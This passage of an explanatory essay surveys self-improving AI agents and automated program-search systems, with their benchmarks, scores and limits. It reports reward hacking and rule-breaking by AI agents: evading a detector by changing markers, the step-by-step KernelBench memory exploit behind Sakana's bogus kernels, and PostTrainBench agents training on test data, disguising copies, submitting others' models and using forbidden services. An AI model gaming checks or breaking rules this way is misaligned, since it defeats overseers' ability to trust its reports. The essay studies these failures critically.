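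Over 150 iterations, one agent reached an average of 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. The edits that produced it included better records of tool use and ways to delete imitated calls from the model's text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits. It had replaced the markers with a different format, though the agents were instructed not to change them, so the detector found nothing and the problem remained.

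The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents, and such exploits were more frequent when the code was visible. But hiding the detector could not protect the markers, because the code that wrote them was part of the agent. Lenat had solved a similar problem with Eurisko's H59 by using code that the program could not modify. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, recording tool calls outside the agent's own code would have closed this particular loophole.

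### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that agents that are good at coding will produce good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), from a team at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology that included Schmidhuber, challenges this assumption with evidence that an agent's own score was often a poor guide to how well its descendants would do.

They proposed judging an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The measure is clade metaproductivity, or CMP. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, a later successor, give the estimate used during the search as

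CMP(a) = S / (S + F)

where S and F are the total numbers of tasks passed and failed by agent a and all its descendants. Suppose A and B are both children of the first agent. A has two children, A1 and A2. B has one child, B1, which has a child of its own, B2. Each has attempted ten tasks.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Own score | CMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50% | (5 + 3 + 2)/30 = 33% |
| A1 | 3 | 30% | 3/10 = 30% |
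| A2 | 2 | 20% | 2/10 = 20% |
| B | 4 | 40% | (4 + 6 + 7)/30 = 57% |
| B1 | 6 | 60% | (6 + 7)/20 = 65% |
| B2 | 7 | 70% | 7/10 = 70% |

A itself scores higher than B, but B's lineage is improving while A's is getting worse, so CMP ranks B well above A. The search draws a random value for each agent from the range its results make plausible, then picks the agent with the largest value, rather than always taking the one with the highest CMP. Agents with few results have wide ranges, so they can still be picked.

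The estimate has weaknesses. A new agent has no descendants, so its CMP is just its own score. Averaging also lowers the score of a line that has produced one excellent agent and several failures, although continuing that line might help find the best agent.

The team proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true CMP would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real search has only estimates from a limited number of tests, so the theorem does not guarantee its results. In experiments, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* outperformed earlier self-improving agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it needed significantly less computing. An agent developed with the small model GPT-5-mini, then run with GPT-5 on the related benchmark SWE-bench Lite, matched the best officially checked human-designed agents.

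### Sharing discoveries between branches

In a family tree of agents, a useful tool passes only to the descendants of the agent that invented it. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) also lets agents learn from other branches. The system chooses two parents at a time, and each reads the code changes, failed attempts and test results of both before editing its own code.

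The system chooses parent agents based on performance × √novelty. It calculates an agent's novelty by comparing the test tasks that agent solves with those solved by the four most similar agents. The system can therefore choose an agent that solves unusual tasks over one with a slightly higher score.

| Benchmark | Darwin Gödel Machine | Group-Evolving Agents |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 71.0% |
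| Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |

Both methods produced the same number of agents, and each full run cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. Of nine tools that helped in the SWE-bench runs, the best group-evolved agent had eight and the best agent from the other method had five. The four tools that the latter lacked existed in other branches, which supports the argument for sharing.

The size of the SWE-bench lead is less certain, because the two scores may come from different numbers of tasks. A score of 56.7% is possible on 60 tasks (34 solved) but not on the benchmark's 500, while 71.0% is possible on 500 tasks (355 solved) but not on 60.

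To save money, Weng and colleagues began each run with Claude Haiku 4.5 and switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third or half. Part of the rise within each run, including the group method's rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench, therefore also came from the better model. Both methods switched models in the same way, so the comparison between them is still fair in this respect. The comparison with human-designed agents is only rough, because those agents used GPT-5.

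In a separate test, the researchers put a bug into one agent's code. Repairing it took 1.4 iterations on average when the agent could learn from a partner without the bug, and 5 when it worked alone. Weng and colleagues caution that the method might also accumulate changes that conflict with what people intended, or code too tangled to understand.

### Hyperagents: an editable improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cannot edit the instructions that tell o1 how to look for improvements. Those instructions, which people wrote for coding, do not suit other work. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction on editing them. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and a second part makes improvements by editing both the first part and itself.

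This brought no advantage on coding. Hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers then tried two other tasks, paper review and reward design. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In reward design, it writes the reward used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the agent wrote rewards for walking. In the held-out test, it had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores from five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

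| System | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored zero in paper review because it did not answer in the required format, so the score does not show how well it could review papers. The hyperagents scored higher than the hand-customised system, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the fairest conclusion is that they did about as well without hand-customisation.

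Zhang and colleagues also ran a test close to the swap test that the Darwin Gödel Machine lacked. They define improvement@k as the gain in test score from a starting agent to the best of k new agents, with the improver held fixed. They gave hyperagents that had developed on paper review and reward design a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They transferred each of a hyperagent's two parts with and without the other to separate their effects.

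| Improver | Task-solving part at the start | Median gain after 50 new agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 |
| Original | Transferred | 0.100 |
| Transferred | Original | 0.620 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the transferred improver. Improvers from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain on the same task. The hyperagents had written a tracker that compared scores across generations and a memory that stored conclusions and plans. In one entry, a hyperagent noted that a recent change had over-corrected, so that the agent now accepted 94% of papers, and proposed stricter criteria for the next version. Such tools are useful for improving almost anything, which would explain why they transferred.

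This is stronger evidence of recursive improvement than the frozen-improver test, because both improvers worked from the same starting point. But the starting agent scored zero because it did not use the right format, so part of the gain came from learning how to present an answer. The advantage also faded with time. After 200 iterations in which the improver could keep changing, hyperagents that began with code transferred from earlier self-improvement scored 0.640 and those that began from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

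When the researchers instead started from ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, the system raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. They stress that the language model, the tasks, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents stayed fixed. They write that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

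### The Red Queen: an evaluator that changes too

Alex Iacob of the University of Cambridge says in *The Red Queen hypothesis* that a fixed test limits self-improvement. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues introduced in mid-2026, therefore improves the evaluators along with the agents. It is named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

To keep scores comparable, the system divides the search into periods called epochs.

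1. Within an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and scores every agent that depends on it.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it does better on those examples.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and starts scoring agents again as needed.

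To limit the role of luck, the system ranks candidates by a cautious estimate of their success rate. In the coding runs, the true rate should exceed this estimate with 95% probability. An agent that passes 9 of 10 tasks therefore ranks below one that passes 80 of 100, with estimates of about 64% and 73%.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, the new system developed a code reviewer alongside the programmer. The baseline was a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine with an editable improver and fixed evaluators. Both systems used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The new system's best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the baseline and 68.8% for the model in a standard harness. The first two figures match 23 and 21 tasks out of 28, so the lead may be as small as two tasks. On Polyglot, the new system scored 71.7% and the baseline 69.9%.

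The larger differences came in writing scientific papers, a task with no answer key. Four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers by the comparison system's writer and 38.8% of papers by the new system's writer, for a similar amount of computing. A longer search raised the new system's rate to 40.5%. One reviewer came from the new system itself, but the other three also accepted more of its papers, so the improvement was not limited to its own reviewer. No human read the papers, so the improvement may still be limited to AI reviewers.

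Iacob and colleagues found one bias that AI reviewers can share. The comparison system's reviewer accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To counter this, the new system rewarded candidates, after each change of reviewer, for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate. It agreed with the real decisions on human papers 80% of the time, somewhat less often than the comparison system's reviewer did. Equal acceptance rates would be right only if the two sets of papers were equally good, which the experiment did not establish.

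The results for mathematical proofs were weaker. With similar computing power, the new system's prover and the comparison system's both averaged 3.73 out of 7. With a longer search, the new system's prover averaged 4.33, above the 4.07 of a human-designed prover, but this lead disappeared when the researchers excluded the grader their system had developed. The human-designed prover also earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of attempts versus 48.3%.

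The researchers call the work preliminary and say longer searches are needed to show how far it can go. They also acknowledge that the examples with known answers may limit how good an evaluator can become. To try to get past that limit, they rewarded reviewers for rejecting papers that earlier reviewers had wrongly accepted, but someone still has to decide which acceptances were wrong. In this experiment, the system counted every acceptance of a machine-written paper by the old reviewer as a mistake.

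## AlphaEvolve, the AI CUDA Engineer and AIDE²: automated search for better programs

The Darwin Gödel Machine searches for better versions of a coding agent. A similar search can improve any program whose results a computer can score, including the programs that AI companies use to train their models. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses to write code.

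### How the search works

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as an evolutionary system with a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. The system repeats four steps.

1. Select. The system picks some of the better programs found so far.
2. Edit. A language model changes them to make new candidates.
3. Score. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs each candidate and gives it a score.
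4. Keep. The best candidates become material for later edits.

The loop changes only the programs, while the language model's weights and the evaluator stay fixed. The user also supplies a description of the problem and a first program, typically a naive solution.

Writing a good evaluator can be the hardest part. If a user asks for a faster sorting program but measures only speed, the search will soon find one that returns the list unsorted. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

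### A small gain in Gemini's training

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which make up much of the arithmetic in training. This made one kernel, a small program that runs on the AI chip, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, another common operation, by up to 32.5%. It also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

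The gap between 23% and 1% would make sense if the kernel took up about 5% of training time. A kernel that is 23% faster runs in 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its former time, and saving 19% of 5% reduces training time by about 1%. Even eliminating the kernel's running time would then save only about 5%.

This is a real improvement loop, because Gemini models wrote code that now helps to train Gemini models, and saving 1% of such a large training bill is worthwhile. But taking slightly less time to train doesn't make a model better at programming. The gains would compound only if Google used the savings to build a model that then found larger savings. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle takes months.

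### The kernels that did no work

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, the programming language for Nvidia's chips. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the equivalent operations in PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks. Within days, outside programmers found that some of the kernels were bogus. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that the system had in effect graded its own work.

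Sakana then acknowledged a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common exploit of this kind. Suppose the task is to double the numbers 1, 2 and 3.

1. The test runs the standard program, which writes the correct answer, 2, 4 and 6, into a block of the chip's memory.
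2. The test releases the block without erasing it.
3. The new kernel asks for memory to hold its own answer and happens to receive the same block.
4. The kernel does nothing, so the block still contains 2, 4 and 6.
5. The test reads the block, finds the correct answer and passes the kernel.

A kernel that does nothing takes almost no time to run, so the evaluator records a very large speed-up and the search builds on that kernel. The search would favour such a kernel even if a language model had produced it by mistake.

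In the best-known correction, a kernel that Sakana had credited with a 150-fold speed-up turned out to be three times slower than the standard version. *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a news report republished by Kowatek, quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who traced the problem to a subtle error in the code. This result is for one kernel and doesn't mean that Sakana's kernels were slower on average.

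Sakana apologised, made its test code stricter and promised to revise its results. Later that year its researchers released a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which checks kernels under more varied conditions. The Stanford lab also tightened KernelBench and published guidance on judging whether a claimed speed is plausible. Checking plausibility can reveal exploits that nobody anticipated. For example, PyTorch's matrix routines already use much of a chip's capacity, so a 100-fold gain over them is more likely to be an error than a real improvement.

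### AIDE²: rewriting a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that applies program search to an agent that itself does program search. AIDE² has two loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent improves the code for tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling puzzle. It sees a public score for each attempt and stops when it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code. The system then runs the new version on all the tasks and grades it on private data:

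grade = (1/T) × the sum of its private scores on the T tasks

Suppose an agent's solutions to three tasks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the public data but 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 on the private data. Its public average is 0.8, but its grade is 0.67. A new version replaces the current one only if its grade is higher. About a quarter of the rewrites that this rule rejected had beaten the current version on the public scores, so a loop that used those scores would have accepted them.

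The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven of them, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which humans had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop that tries 99 useless changes will accept about four by luck. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites. Results on four outside benchmarks are much stronger evidence, because those benchmarks played no part in choosing the rewrites.

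| Agent | Programming contests | Machine-learning contests | Research code | Weather forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Version 85 (final) | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Weco's own agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

Higher is better in every column. The final version clearly improved on the starting one and matched or beat Weco's agent on all four tests. Most of the improvement came by version 47, after which only the programming contest scores clearly rose further. The weather result is impressive because none of the selection tasks involved physics, but it comes from one task and three runs. In all three runs, both improved versions made the same kind of changes to the forecasting program.

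Many of the changes to the agent were practical. The starting version always built on its best solution and included its whole history in every request to the language model. The final version alternates between five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. It also sends a short summary instead of the history, which made requests about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Shorter requests let the agent try more solutions for the same money, but this can't explain the gain on research code, where the limit was on steps rather than money.

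The final version also patched the private scoring program for one task, which had been marking every test case as failed whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair seems legitimate, but it shows that an agent's code could affect its own private grade, and part of the rise to 0.778 may come from the repair. The outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

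### Fewer speed-ups that vanished in use

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on kernel writing, a kind of task the loop had not used. Each agent sped up kernels in an isolated test. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speed-up remained. They counted a kernel as an exploit if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that gain or crashed in training. For example, a kernel that was 40% faster in isolation but only 10% faster in training would count.

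The rate fell from 55% for the starting version to 39% for version 47 and 32% for the final one. Weco's own agent was also at 39%. Out of 38 combinations of kernel and training program, these percentages are about 21, 15 and 12 cases.

The decline is encouraging because nobody had asked the loop to reduce exploits. However, the definition of an exploit is broad and includes kernels that work without cheating in one setting but fail in another. An agent that found fewer speed-ups of any kind would also have a lower rate. The loop added an instruction telling the final agent to prefer general solutions because a hidden test would decide the score. That instruction is one possible cause of the decline, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

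### Whether the improved agent was a better improver

Srikanth and colleagues call AIDE² recursive because each round edits the version that the previous round accepted. But Weco's own agent proposed every rewrite in the main run, so the run produced better research agents without showing that any of them was better at producing the next one.

To find out, the researchers ran a swap test of the improver, which they call an ignition test. Both arms started from version 47. In one arm, version 47 also proposed the rewrites, and in the other, Weco's agent did. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps.

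The average final grades were 0.780 with version 47 as the improver and 0.782 with Weco's agent. Version 47 got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for Weco's agent, so it may have learned faster. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and they say more runs would be prohibitively expensive. The frozen-improver test of the Darwin Gödel Machine had found a modest advantage for improved agents, but its fixed improver was the crude first agent, which is easier to beat than the polished human design used here.

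### PostTrainBench: agents that train models

A more direct step towards self-improvement is for an agent to train a language model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one powerful chip. The agents had to train the model to do well on the benchmark, using any method they liked. Companies use this stage of training, called post-training, to make a base model follow instructions and solve problems.

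The researchers tested each agent on four base models and seven benchmarks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, produced models that averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months earlier, had reached only 9.9%.

The gain in ability was smaller than these figures suggest. Without any training, the base models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the first improvement therefore comes from teaching a model to answer in the right format, which Rank and colleagues expect could alone take agents to around 30%. On narrow targets, agents sometimes beat the developers' own versions. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B specifically for a test of calling software functions correctly, and it scored 89%. Google's version, which was built as a general assistant,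 scored 67%.

Agents also broke the rules, which forbade training on test questions or submitting a different model. A language model checked each run, and any run it flagged received the base model's score. In one set of evaluations it raised 23 flags for contaminated training data, across five agents. The violations included:

- Copying the test. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times in its training data.
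- Disguising copied questions. Claude Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the names of functions in coding problems but left the problems unchanged.
- Submitting someone else's work. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 handed in the developer's finished model.
- Using a forbidden service. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it could not use OpenAI's service to write training data, then did so more than four hours later. The rule had probably dropped out of its working memory by then.

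In earlier trials with simpler instructions, an agent had edited the evaluation code to raise its score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, and Rank and colleagues infer that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. They may be right, but ability alone doesn't determine how often an agent cheats, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags.

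Newer agents have narrowed the gap. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for three of the four base models. Starting from Qwen3-4B, which scored 4.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a model that scored 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 produced one that scored 30.8%. The developer's version scored 44.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's model beat the developer's at function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, but was far behind in creative writing, 13.6% to 49.2%.

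### AI4AI-Bench: agents that change how models learn

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench by finding good training data, without inventing anything that would help train another model. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that recursive improvement depends mainly on better training algorithms. The chip eventually limits how fast kernels can get, but a better algorithm can be used in every later training run.

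Their benchmark has ten research projects, each with its own training method. An agent has four hours to change the code and can test its ideas on a quick substitute measure. The researchers then rerun the code from the beginning, for up to 12 hours, and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent can't reach. Only the code carries over, so an agent can't submit a downloaded model. This protection is incomplete because on some projects the quick measure uses data from the same collection as the final test.

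On the scoring scale, 0.1 is the result of the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result. For anything better than the original:

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance from the original to perfect that the agent has closed)

One project removes weights from a language model while trying to keep its predictions accurate. Accuracy is measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The original method gave a perplexity of 53.4, and one agent reduced it to 16.2. On a logarithmic scale, the agent closed (ln 53.4 − ln 16.2) / ln 53.4, or 30%, of the distance to a perfect perplexity of 1. Its score is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

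Across 290 attempts, the average score was 0.166, and 124 attempts did worse than the original algorithm. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores look lower than they should because a perfect score would require a perplexity of 1, which means predicting every word with certainty, and that is impossible for real text.

Chi and colleagues also had a language model sort 263 of the submissions by what they changed. Of these, 141 changed only how the training ran, for example its length or learning rate, and scored 0.126 on average. The other 122 changed the learning method, for example by rewriting the error that training reduces, and scored 0.226 on average. Stronger systems changed the learning method more often, so those changes may not have caused the better scores. With more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64%,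 and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

Some of the highest scores would not carry over to other training runs. In a puzzle project, several agents achieved perfect results by replacing trial-and-error learning with imitation of the best moves. This solution was clever and legitimate, but it works only where a program can already calculate the best moves. *Singularity-Bench* (November 2026) covers a wider range of work, from pre-training to coordinating clusters of computers.

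### What AI companies report about themselves

OpenAI has its own measure, the Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Index, with tasks drawn from AI research. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), its July launch announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. OpenAI published four related scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging research systems | 50.0% | 68.3% |
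| Writing kernels | 29.3% | 61.1% |
| Training a small language model (NanoGPT) | 2.65% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 57.9% |

The plain averages of the four scores are 30.2% and 47.3%, so the index must weight them unequally or include other results. OpenAI did not publish the formula with the scores. It also chose the tasks and ran the tests, many of them internal, so outsiders can't check the total. The improvement on every test is good evidence that GPT-5.6 is more useful for research. Despite its name, the index measures skill at research tasks. A model could score 100% without anyone having used it to build a better model. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

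Models already help to build other models. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna from a rather vague prompt. OpenAI said the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It acknowledged that such figures do not measure research progress on their own, since people can use agents more without making more discoveries.

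Anthropic has said that Claude leads 26% of its model research. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that AI writes more than 80% of the company's code, and explained why this was not yet genuine recursive self-improvement. Both figures are shares of the work, but the 26% is more relevant because leading research involves deciding what to try. It still depends on what Anthropic counts as a piece of research and as leading one, since a hundred routine experiments could outweigh one important idea.

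Progress need not accelerate even if AI does a large share of the work. Suppose AI takes over 26% of the work on a new model and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. The project then takes 74% as long, so it is about 1.35 times as fast. If the resulting model can take over only the same 26%, the next project will also be 1.35 times as fast as one without AI, with no further acceleration. Recursive gains require each new model to speed up the work more than the last one did. A company could check this by running the same research project with the old and new models and comparing how much each speeds it up.

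Anthropic came closer to measuring research itself in an experiment with nine automated researchers. Their problem was how to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The measure was the share of the lost performance that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − weak model) / (strong model trained on true answers − weak model)

If the weak model scored 60% and the strong one could reach 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The automated researchers recovered 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the automated researchers had more working hours and could look for new methods. They also exploited their evaluation in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, even though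 its staff had designed the experiment with automated researchers in mind.
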